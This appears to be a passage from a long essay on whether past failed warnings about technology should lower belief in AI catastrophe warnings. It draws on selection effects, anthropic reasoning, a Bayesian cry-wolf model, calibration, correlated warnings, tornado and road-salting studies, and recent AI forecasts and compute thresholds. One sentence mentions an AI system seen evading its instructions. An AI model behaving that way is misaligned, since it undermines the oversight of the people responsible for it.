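None of Mazur's 31 warnings was about the end of civilisation. Even the military ones, such as those about nerve gas disposal or a nuclear test on an Alaskan island, concerned the health of limited groups of people. A sceptic can accept that 58 per cent of the warnings were true and still give any new technology a 2 per cent chance of being catastrophic, because none of the 18 true warnings was followed by harm on that scale.

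Scientists can test a health warning by feeding a sweetener to rats or comparing thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers, and other scientists can repeat the work. This is probably why warnings from orthodox research did so well. Arnold Toynbee could not test his forecast of ever larger wars in this way, because he had no second civilisation to test it on. Scientific training may therefore be worth much less for warnings of civilisational ruin than it was in Mazur's cases, except where part of the mechanism can be tested on a small scale.

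Whether a past warning came from a laboratory or a campaign made a large difference to how likely it was to be right. It would have made no difference if alarm had nothing to do with danger, as the strongest version of the argument from origins claims. People can be skilled at spotting harm, at least when they have evidence they can check. That lesson does carry over to AI, so the question for any new warning is how much evidence of this kind supports it.

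### How a record becomes lopsided

No one has produced a count like Mazur's for warnings of civilisational ruin, so both sides depend on the examples that people happen to remember. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to enter the record. Its size follows a simple rule, with odds here meaning the number of false alarms for each true warning:

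recorded odds = real odds × (chance of recording a false alarm ÷ chance of recording a true warning)

Suppose people have given 100 warnings, half of them true and half false. If historians record 40 of the false warnings but only ten of the true ones, 80 per cent of the recorded warnings will be false. A reader could check every entry and find no mistake, because the error comes from the warnings left out.

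People who compile lists of panics are usually looking for warnings that failed, so Alexander's point about examples found by searching applies to their lists. It applies equally to lists of ignored warnings. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, in 2001, consisted entirely of cases in which governments were warned and did nothing. Its editors invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution and received none that they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner are therefore comparing two collections that people chose by outcome, not representative samples, when they say that false positives are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings.

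Compilers can also misjudge the cases they include. Hansen and Tickner cite *Global Warming and Other Eco-Myths* (2002) as one of the books that claim excessive regulation. Its editor, Ronald Bailey, later used the failed forecasts of Russell and Ehrlich to argue against a pause in AI research. A reader who relied on the book's title in 2002 would have counted a true warning as a false one. In 2005, Bailey announced that the evidence had persuaded him that the planet was warming.

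### Checking the pandemic forecast

James Lewis's list of failed prophecies also includes the 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, an entry worth checking.

Lewis's Covid-19 death toll of seven million is roughly the number that governments reported to the WHO. Many countries did little testing, and some don't register most deaths, so researchers use excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the pandemic. It includes undiagnosed Covid deaths and deaths from other causes in overloaded hospitals, minus any deaths that lockdowns prevented, such as those on the roads.

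In May 2022 the WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Governments had reported about 5.4 million Covid deaths for those years. A year later the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the full toll was at least 20 million. "Tens of millions" means 20 million or more, so the pundit was about right on the number, going by the WHO's figures. "Quickly" is more doubtful, since the deaths were spread over two to three years, though the pandemic began within about a year of the forecast.

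Covid-19 would probably have killed more people without vaccines. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year. Some other forecasts of the time look too high. In September 2019 an international panel, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, well above the usual estimates for Covid-19.

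Lewis's entry is therefore closer to a hit than a miss. The famine forecasts on the same list did fail. But such lists contain so few hits that correcting a single entry can double the estimate from Laplace's rule.

### Warnings that became ordinary history

When a warning comes true, people remember the disaster and tend to forget that anyone predicted it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes from leaded petrol would slowly poison people in cities. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, opposed the fuel at a government conference the same year. A committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and companies went on selling leaded petrol for about half a century. People who discount AI warnings because past warnings failed can still say that nobody foresaw the harm from lead, and many readers would agree. The story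 is now treated as part of the history of pollution, and collections of old fears about technology seldom include it.

The shoe-shop X-ray machine is a smaller example. According to Mazur, the early warnings came from scientists who had no grievance against the makers and relied on accepted evidence that high doses of radiation cause cancer. American states began to ban the machines in the 1950s. They are now in museums, where visitors are more likely to wonder how anyone could have used them than to ask who objected.

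Researchers have done little to measure this effect. The publisher of Mazur's book quotes a review in the journal *Choice* saying that no comparable study exists of warnings that were neither hyped nor heeded but later proved true. Without one, nobody can say how many warnings like Henderson's are missing from the record.

### Disasters that people prevented

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look false afterwards. But anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim that their warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence. That evidence is much better for the ozone layer than for the Millennium Bug.

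In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and later measurements tied it to chlorine. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, and the loss stopped growing after emissions fell.

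A team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated what would have happened if production of ozone-depleting gases had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, published in 2009, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. This is only a model, and companies might eventually have cut production even without a treaty. Still, the ozone layer's survival is not a good reason to call the warning false. Joseph Bast and two co-authors rejected the warning in a 1994 book, which is how it got onto Hansen and Tickner's list of 88.

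The Millennium Bug is more complicated, because people warned of several things at once. The fault was real, since many programs stored the year as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, businesses and governments spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide finding and fixing these programs, and some faults they missed did harm. In Sheffield, a computer that miscalculated mothers' ages gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

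Sceptics of the Y2K repairs point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea started late, spent little by American or British standards, and had few serious failures in January 2000. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money was wasted, and that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the problem, has replied that engineers found and fixed many faults that would have been serious. Countries that started late also depended less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already corrected.

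This comparison is more useful than the quiet New Year itself. Suppose that the danger, if real, had a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a country that did nothing and a 10 per cent chance in a country that made repairs. Someone who thought the danger was 50 per cent likely to be real should lower that to 47 per cent after a quiet New Year in the country that made repairs, but to 9 per cent after one in the country that did nothing. Every country did at least something, so the strength of the real evidence falls somewhere in between.

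Repairs for the Millennium Bug seem to have prevented a great many errors in billing, payrolls and records, and perhaps some dangerous ones. The evidence that they prevented plane crashes or accidental nuclear attacks is very weak, because nothing close to either happened in the countries that prepared least. The warnings about routine errors were mostly right, but the warnings of catastrophe were probably false alarms. Anyone who lists the Millennium Bug as a failed warning should say which kind they mean.

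### Extinction and the missing observers

Human extinction would leave nobody to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate the risk of such disasters from how often they have happened will therefore underestimate it. They discuss asteroid impacts, exploding stars and volcanic eruptions large enough to threaten life across the planet.

In their main example, each of 1,000 inhabited planets has a one in two chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, and its inhabitants have only a one in ten chance of surviving an eruption. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 of the 500 that do still have inhabitants afterwards. When the inhabitants of these 550 planets look back over the period, they will find an eruption on only 50 planets, or one in 11. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

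The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), accepts this arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question, because the survivors don't know the true chance and are trying to estimate it from what they see. They should also consider that dangerous planets rarely last long enough to have historians.

His point is clearer with an example in which a million planets have a one in two chance of an eruption in each period, and another million have a one in 11 chance. After 11 periods, about 540 of the dangerous planets and about 38,600 of the quiet ones will have had exactly one eruption and survived it. Someone who looks back on one eruption in 11 periods is therefore about 72 times as likely to live on a quiet planet as on a dangerous one, if both kinds were equally common at the start. The one in ten chance of surviving an eruption reduces both groups equally,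 so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the observed frequency is still a fair guide to the risk.

Thomas compares this with a study of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat Mediterranean food learns nothing from finding that none has died of a heart attack. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on that diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Lists of panics resemble the first study, because the compiler went looking for a particular outcome. Thomas thinks humanity's survival should count as evidence in the way the second study does. Part of his argument depends on how people should reason about which observer they are. Philosophers disagree about this, and he expects the step to be controversial. But he seems right on his main point, that humanity's survival has some value as evidence even though people could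 not have observed their own extinction.

A longer record of survival is stronger evidence that a risk is low. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Thomas discusses an earlier calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, in which survival for that long is about a million times more likely if the risk of natural extinction is one in 100 million a year than if it is seven in 100,000. The record for new technologies is far too short to provide similarly strong evidence. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation every year, civilisation would still have had a 44 per cent chance of surviving until now.

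Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, their argument covers only disasters that leave no observers. An accident that killed one person in ten would leave billions of them. No accident with any technology has killed even one person in a hundred worldwide, and sceptics can cite this without correcting for missing observers. This record is good evidence against dangers that would usually cause smaller disasters before the largest one, but much weaker evidence against all-or-nothing dangers, such as the black hole that some people feared from the Large Hadron Collider.

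### False alarms that nobody remembers

The record can also be distorted in the opposite direction, because most false alarms are dull once they are over and people forget them. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases include fears about electric blankets, nightlights and computer screens that few readers under 50 will have heard of. The researchers could find those fears only because someone had written them down, and there must be many more that no one collected.

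After a disaster, people also look for whoever predicted it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. An official commission made their warning famous. The shuttle had already flown 24 times and landed safely, but no commission went through the files of those flights to count the objections raised before them. If engineers often raised objections before a launch, the famous one makes such objections look more reliable than they were.

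Lawless's collection has this weakness too, because his team worked from alarms that had become major news. If two similar false alarms were forgotten for every one he included, and no true warnings were forgotten, Mazur's 13 false alarms would become 39, and the false share would rise from 42 to 68 per cent. For 97 per cent of warnings to be false, as in the sceptics' imagined world, there would have to be about 44 forgotten false alarms for every one in the collection. That is hard to believe if the count covers only alarms big enough to reach the national news, but quite possible if it includes every worry anyone has ever voiced about a new machine.

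## How false alarms and correlated warnings should change belief

We could count every past false alarm and still not know how much less to believe the next warning. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises false alarms about a wolf, and the villagers ignore him when one does come. The trust he loses is the cry-wolf discount. Bayes' rule shows how large this discount should be and where it should stop.

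Suppose a wolf comes on 5 per cent of nights. The villagers think the boy is probably careful, and put the chance of that at 80 per cent. If he isn't careful, he is a joker. A careful boy cries out on 90 per cent of nights with a wolf and on 10 per cent of nights without one. A joker cries out on half of all nights, whether or not there is a wolf. A false alarm is therefore five times as probable from a joker as from a careful boy. If the boy begins with false alarms on successive nights, the villagers' beliefs should change like this:

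| False alarms so far | Chance that he is careful | Likelihood ratio of his next cry | Chance of a wolf when he next cries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4.6 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 2.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.2 | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.05 | 5% |

The last column falls towards 5 per cent but never below it. By then the villagers are almost sure that he is a joker, so the likelihood ratio of his cry is close to 1, and they should believe roughly what they would have believed if he had not been on watch.

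The boy's cry could push the villagers' estimate of the chance of a wolf below the initial 5 per cent only if he cried out less often when a wolf was near than when there was none. The villagers should then worry when he was silent. People who discount AI warnings don't seem to think that silence from researchers would be a bad sign, so the warnings can't be a reason to think AI is safer than if nobody had spoken.

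A long run of nights without a wolf may also persuade the villagers that wolves are rarer than they thought. That is a good reason to lower the 5 per cent figure, whether or not the boy ever raised an alarm. This reasoning belongs to the argument from outcomes, and anyone who uses it should not count the same nights again as evidence against the boy.

The nights when the boy keeps quiet are evidence too. Suppose his three false alarms came within 14 nights, and on the other 11 there was no wolf and he kept quiet. A careful boy keeps quiet on 90 per cent of nights without a wolf, while a joker does so on only half. This 14-night record is therefore about five times as probable if the boy is careful as if he is a joker. The villagers should now be 95 per cent sure that he is careful. When he next cries out, they should put the chance of a wolf at 28 per cent, which is higher than they would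 have put it at the start.

We can learn little from a list of someone's false alarms without also counting the times they could have raised an alarm and didn't. We should heavily discount an AI warning from someone who earlier predicted ruin from nuclear power, genetic engineering and the internet, but discount it much less, or not at all, if that person stayed calm about all three. Lists of past panics don't help us tell these two people apart, because they group alarms by technology and don't record who stayed calm.

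The calculation also applies to only one boy. If a second boy takes over the flock, the villagers have no record for him, and the first boy's false alarms are evidence about him only if the two have something in common, such as a taste for the same joke. Similarly, Paul Ehrlich's failed forecasts of famine are a good reason to distrust Ehrlich, but they are evidence against Evan Hubinger's warnings about AI only if the two men have something relevant in common.

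### Why good warnings usually come to nothing

Even the careful boy would be wrong about two cries in three, because nights without a wolf are much more common than nights with one. He could avoid some of the blame by saying how likely he thought the wolf was. We can judge a warner who does this by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Warnings given at 10 per cent, for example, should come true about one time in ten.

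Such warnings will often fail many times in a row. If ten warnings are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For 20 warnings it is about 12 per cent. The table covers other probabilities, and its last column gives the shortest run of failures that would be surprising, meaning it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening.

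| Probability of each warning | Chance that 10 all fail | Chance that 20 all fail | Failures in a row that would be a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 25% | 6% | 0.3% | 11 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 299 |

Only people who gave low probabilities can use this defence, and the people behind the most famous failed warnings on the sceptics' lists did not. Joseph Grew was certain of war with the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell's odds amount to a 75 per cent chance of extinction, and Reason quotes him as saying that it might well come before the end of the century. If six independent warnings each had a 75 per cent chance of coming true, all six would fail only about once in 4,000 tries. So Mueller's eminent men were badly overconfident, unless their warnings were so closely connected that they would all fail together.

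A warning can also be worth acting on when it will probably come to nothing. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss that it would avert, and *p* the probability of the danger. Taking the precaution costs *C* for certain, and doing without it costs *p* × *L* on average. The precaution pays when

*p* > *C* / *L*

A precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss it would avert is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 1 per cent. Suppose a town takes such a precaution after each of 100 warnings, and each warning has a 5 per cent chance of being correct. About 95 of the precautions will turn out to be unnecessary, but all 100 together will cost as much as one disaster and avert about five.

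The psychologist Jared LeClerc showed the same thing with real forecasts in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). He asked students to manage winter road maintenance for 60 nights, using forecasts for two towns in Washington State. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 per cent. A computer advised each student when to salt, and LeClerc varied between groups how likely a freeze had to be before it did so. He counted a false alarm whenever the computer advised salting and no freeze followed. The costs in the table follow from his figures.

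| Computer advises salt at | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The best advice about road ice was a false alarm 64 per cent of the time, and the advice with the fewest false alarms cost the most to follow. Historians of panics should use the term "false alarm" more strictly than weather forecasters do, because a 25 per cent chance of ice is a real danger even if the road stays dry that night.

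The cost rule works well for roads because the costs are known and the same decision comes up every night. It is much harder to use for human extinction, where the loss is so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any precaution. The man who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider could have used the rule as easily as Hubinger, and sceptics are right to object to that. Their objection can be partly answered by including in *L* only the loss that a precaution would avert. If a law removed a tenth of the danger, the probability needed to justify it would be ten times as high as for a law that removed all of it. *C* should also include the benefits people give up and any new dangers the precaution creates. These corrections can raise the threshold a great deal, but they require estimates that nobody can make with much confidence.

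### Mueller's joke about being 90 per cent right

Calibration is also relevant to John Mueller's joke that forecasters who put the risk at 10 per cent will claim to have been 90 per cent right if humanity survives the decade. Mueller finds them "more cagey" than Hans Morgenthau, whose credibility suffered as the years passed without a nuclear war. He expects that few people will notice if the forecasters are wrong.

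He has a point about the single forecast. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, one who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 1 per cent. The first therefore gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving the decade, and the second gives it 99 per cent. If humanity survives, the reader's trust in the first should fall only from 50 per cent to about 48. Russell risked much more of his reputation with his 75 per cent forecast. A reader who began with equal trust in him and a rival who said 5 per cent should have lowered their trust in Russell from 50 per cent to about 21 by the end of the century.

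Repeating the forecast doesn't add much evidence against it either. If someone correctly warned of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe at the start of each of five decades, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that all five passed safely. The chance of seeing no catastrophe would fall below 5 per cent only after 29 decades.

If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction can't claim to have been 90 per cent right. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score such forecasts. His method subtracts 1 from the stated probability if the event happened, or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result, so a lower score is better. If humanity survives, the forecaster who said 10 per cent scores 0.01 and a sceptic who said 1 per cent scores 0.0001, which is slightly better. If humanity dies out, they score 0.81 and 0.98.

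To answer Mueller, a warner could forecast enough smaller, nearer-term events on the path to the catastrophe that the forecasts can be scored together. Otherwise, the only support for the 10 per cent estimate is the argument behind it, and the warner can't expect credit for the estimate itself because events can hardly refute it.

### When 20 failures count as two

The figure of 12 per cent for 20 failed warnings assumes that the warnings were independent. Correlated warnings tend to be right or wrong together because they share a source, an assumption or a motive, and a list of them contains less information than its length suggests. Statisticians measure this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be as informative:

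effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always turn out the same way. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to stray from its expected value. With *n* independent cases, this variance is the variance of a single case divided by *n*. If every pair of cases has correlation *r*, it is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent cases whose average would be just as uncertain.

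If 20 past warnings have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.9 independent warnings (20 divided by 10.5). At that correlation, even a million warnings count as no more than two. At a correlation of 0.1, the 20 warnings count as about seven.

Nobody can calculate the correlation *r* from a list on which every warning failed, because the outcomes don't vary. People have to judge it from what the warnings had in common. On Mueller's list, Grew, Toynbee, Morgenthau and Schell all feared another great war in the same few decades, between much the same powers. Whatever prevented that war made all four wrong. Their failures are strong evidence that people overestimated the danger of that war, but as evidence about warnings in general, they count for little more than one failure.

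The older fears in Ben Landau-Taylor's history for Palladium fall into about four groups: nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation, and global warming. Suppose a sceptic lists 20 warnings from these four groups, the warnings within each group are either all right or all wrong, and all four groups count as failures. The last assumption favours the sceptic, because people still face nuclear weapons and a warming climate.

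Laplace's rule of succession gives the next warning a 1 in 22 chance of being right after 20 separate failures. If the 20 warnings fall into four correlated groups that count as only four independent failures, and AI belongs to none of those groups, the chance is 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent.

Correlation among the old warnings weakens the evidence that warnings fail, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. It leaves people closer to where they started, which under Laplace's rule is 50 per cent. Grouping the failures makes almost no difference to the sceptic who started at 1 per cent, whose estimate would be 0.8 per cent after 20 separate failures and just under 1 per cent if those 20 were grouped into four.

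### What would link the old warnings to the new ones

The conclusion changes if AI warnings have the same cause as the earlier mistaken ones. Suppose someone thinks two explanations for warnings of ruin are equally likely. In the first, a habit of mind produces the warnings regardless of the danger, and only one in 1,000 comes true. In the second, people base their warnings on evidence, and one in ten comes true. Before looking at the record, this person should think a new warning has about a 5 per cent chance of coming true.

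Then 20 warnings fail. The chance of all 20 failing was 98 per cent under the first explanation and 12 per cent under the second, so the first is now 89 per cent likely. If the AI warnings come from the same source as the other 20, their chance of being right falls to about 1.2 per cent, far below the 1 in 6 from four unrelated groups. But if the AI warnings have a different source, the 20 failures are not evidence about them.

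So the discount depends on finding a common cause that links the people who gave the old warnings to the people warning about AI. The sceptics have offered several, some better than others.

One possible link between these warnings is the lasting appeal of stories about doom, which James Lewis describes in his CSIS essay and Landau-Taylor describes in a different form. This appeal could explain why the public keeps finding such warnings believable. But Landau-Taylor says it has most of its effect after journalists and novelists have taken the argument over from its author. It is therefore stronger evidence of a link between one popular panic and the next than between Ehrlich's reasoning and Stuart Russell's. A reader who knows AI risk only from headlines should apply most of the discount for past false alarms, while one who has read the technical arguments should apply less.

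A shared motive could also link the warnings. A column in The Spectator's *No sacred cows* calls catastrophising about AI "yet another elite boondoggle", and says that the new prophets appeared just as the market for climate alarm collapsed. The columnist thinks that scaremongering is profitable for founders of technology companies, academic computer scientists and failed politicians. The link would be real if the same people had moved from one cause to the other, but computer scientists who worry about AI and climatologists who worry about carbon dioxide are usually different people with different employers. The planet also did get warmer, so if this motive was at work, it produced at least one warning that was largely right.

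The mistake these failed warnings most likely share seems to be extending a trend and assuming that nobody will respond to it. Toynbee did this with the size of wars, and people responded with nuclear deterrence and diplomacy. Ehrlich did it with population growth, and people responded with better crops. Some AI forecasts also extend a trend in what the systems can do, so the earlier failures are a fair reason to doubt the dates those forecasts give and to ask what governments and companies would do along the way.

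Failed warnings are much weaker evidence against Norbert Wiener's argument than against forecasts that extend a trend to a date, because he made no such forecast. He also argued that people might fail to respond because a fast machine could finish before they understood what it was doing. A sceptic using Toynbee against Wiener would have to show that people will be able to see the trouble coming in time, as they could with famine and war.

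### Many warners and one argument

It also matters whether the people warning about AI now reached their views independently. Lewis begins his CSIS essay with a saying widely attributed to the novelist Anatole France, that a foolish thing is still foolish if 50 million people say it. Used against AI warnings, the saying assumes that they are foolish. But it is largely right that the number of people who agree adds little support to a claim when their judgments are not independent.

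Suppose again that the prior probability is 2 per cent and that each expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten independent warnings would multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and raise the probability to 54 per cent. But if all ten experts had accepted the same argument from the same book, their warnings together would provide little more evidence than one, and treating them as independent would put the probability at 54 per cent when it should be about 3 per cent.

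The signatures on an open letter are especially easy to mistake for independent opinions. A thousand signatures with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent opinions, and even with a correlation of 0.1 they count as about ten. Signatories have usually read some of the same papers, and people who are already worried are more likely to sign. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger presumably heard many of the same arguments at Anthropic, so Hubinger's estimate adds less to Coxon's warning than an estimate from someone with different training and a different employer would.

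Agreement about a shared argument still has some value if each person has checked it. A proof is more likely to be valid if 20 mathematicians have worked through it and found no mistake than if only one has. But they could all have accepted a false initial assumption, and checking the later steps would not reveal it. The weak points in arguments about AI are likely to be assumptions of this kind, such as that a very capable system will pursue objectives of its own. Even if a thousand people take this for granted, their agreement is almost no evidence for it, and one good experiment could provide much more.

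Warnings are more independent when they rest on different evidence. An engineer who has watched a system evade its instructions and an economist who has studied how companies cut corners under competition could both be wrong, but probably not for the same reason. However, if they agree that disaster is coming but disagree about nearly every step leading to it, their agreement may come from a shared mood rather than from what either has found.

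Reassurances are not independent of one another either. Bailey and Lewis both use failed forecasts of famine, Mueller and Landau-Taylor both quote Stanley Baldwin, and many columns repeat earlier ones. If fifty writers say that people always panic about technology, they have made one argument, and its strength depends on the historical record.

### How people react to false alarms

All of this concerns how far a false alarm should change belief. Psychologists and economists have also studied how people actually behave after one. Their findings matter to anyone who issues warnings, but the fact that people tire of warnings is not evidence about whether the next danger is real.

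The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the early laboratory work, collected in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock and studied how false alarms affected their fear and their efforts to protect themselves. In one version, he gave three successive warnings over three minutes, and people could act at any point before the shock was due. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. He designed a further experiment to try to separate the effect on fear from the effect on behaviour. His method isolates false alarms well, but a three-minute threat in a laboratory is very different from a warning about the next decade.

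Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory, since about three in four in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places where different shares of recent warnings had been false, controlling for storm strength and other influences. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. The obvious explanation is that people there had stopped taking shelter, but the data cover only casualties, not how people responded to warnings.

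Surveys make that explanation less certain. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that residents of the southeastern United States overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings. Their beliefs about false alarms did not correlate with their county's actual record, and that record did not predict whether they took protective action. Oddly, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. The paper draws on four surveys with 4,162 responses, so a small sample is unlikely to explain these results. But people may report more caution in a survey than they show during a real warning. If people don't know their county's record, something else about counties with more false alarms may explain part of the extra deaths that Simmons and Sutter found.

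Some of the disagreement may come from what counts as a false alarm. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes et al., 2007) questions both the common belief that false alarms make people less willing to respond and the way forecasters count them. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning officially counts as a false alarm, but the people who watched the tornado pass may well be more inclined to take shelter next time.

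LeClerc's road-salting experiment is useful because he controlled the rate of false alarms. He analysed results from 354 of the 388 students he recruited, excluding those who salted every night or didn't seem to take the task seriously. As false alarms fell from 68 to 53 per cent of the computer's advice, the students' average trust in the forecasts rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale. They followed the advice most closely at the two middle false-alarm rates. Among students who saw only the advice, LeClerc found no significant difference between those two rates in trust, compliance or decision quality.

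LeClerc and his supervisor, Joslyn, later published the work as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). A press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, describes the cry-wolf effect they found as moderate.

The students' trust did not match the value of the advice. They gave their highest average rating to the setting with the fewest false alarms, although always following its advice would have cost them $70,000. They gave their lowest to the setting with the most false alarms, where always following the advice would have cost $56,000. In an earlier version of the task, where nearly 60 per cent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, students abandoned the advice after an average of only three nights. LeClerc thinks they probably felt that they were wasting money, although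 the advice would have saved them money in the long run.

The people in the tornado studies may have had better reasons for discounting warnings. Where fewer warnings come true, each new one means a lower chance of a tornado, and sheltering disrupts people's work. Someone who stays at work after a siren may have judged the odds correctly and still be hurt. We therefore can't tell from Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures whether people discounted the warnings too much.

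To keep the public's trust, forecasters can wait until they are surer before they warn. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters did this with tornadoes. They gave fewer false alarms, but they missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover. Kevin Simmons, one of the two economists who wrote the casualty study, told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit. The same policy is harder to defend for a danger that can happen only once, such as extinction, because nobody could learn from a failure to warn.

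The alternative is to tell people the probability. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, which can reduce scepticism and strengthen trust. LeClerc tested a version of this by showing some students the chance of a freeze alongside the computer's advice. At the best setting, their average expected cost fell from about $1,050 a night to $991, and they followed the advice more closely. Showing the probability helped more than reducing false alarms did.

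A stated probability can also lead people to do too little. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worth its cost whenever the chance of a freeze was above about 17 per cent. When the chance was between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw this probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. They apparently thought a chance of about one in five was too low to act on. People may respond the same way to a researcher who puts a danger at 10 per cent, even when a precaution would be well worth taking.

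## The record of warnings about AI itself

Warnings about AI form a narrower reference class that both sides might accept. Using it doesn't require deciding whether AI is like the bicycle, and most of the warnings are recent enough for anyone to check their wording. The wording matters because people often count very different claims together.

Sceptics often begin with GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released only a small version at first, and newspapers reported that it thought the full model too dangerous for the public. OpenAI said people might use the model to generate fake news stories, impersonate others online or automate spam, but didn't suggest that it could end civilisation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Little came of the worry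 for GPT-2 itself, but spammers and propagandists adopted its more capable successors, so the warning looks more early than mistaken.

### Letters, ranges and thresholds

Signatories of the March 2023 open letter that Ronald Bailey answered in *Reason* asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The laboratories built more powerful systems anyway, without a catastrophe. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither text gives a date or a probability for disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more definite. He wrote in *Time* that if anyone built superhumanly intelligent AI in anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone would die. His prediction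 is untested because nobody has yet built such AI.

People can ask for a precaution without predicting disaster if it isn't taken. Still, some signatories presumably thought the next few models would be dangerous. Those models arrived safely, which is evidence against the view that the danger was large.

In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Within months critics were accusing him of crying wolf, although nobody can show before 2043 that his forecast was too early. Sources differ on how likely he thinks catastrophe is. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his odds as 10 to 20 per cent, while Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* quotes him as saying 10 to 50 per cent.

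Other disputed warnings took the form of proposed rules. Regulators can measure the size of a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI policy, proposed audits, strict security and a commitment to pause or withdraw untrustworthy models, starting at 10²³ operations. Developers had already passed that level. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of pieces of text it trained on, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 2, released that summer, this gives

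6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³

or about eight times the threshold. Anyone could download that model, and no catastrophe followed.

If models exceed a threshold without causing harm, that is evidence against the estimate of danger behind the rule. It doesn't refute the rule itself, just as a driver who gets home safely at 80 miles an hour hasn't refuted a speed limit of 70. If 300 models above the threshold had each carried an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 5 per cent. A threshold of 10²³ was too low for a rule meant to catch models that might threaten humanity.

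### A public search for failed predictions

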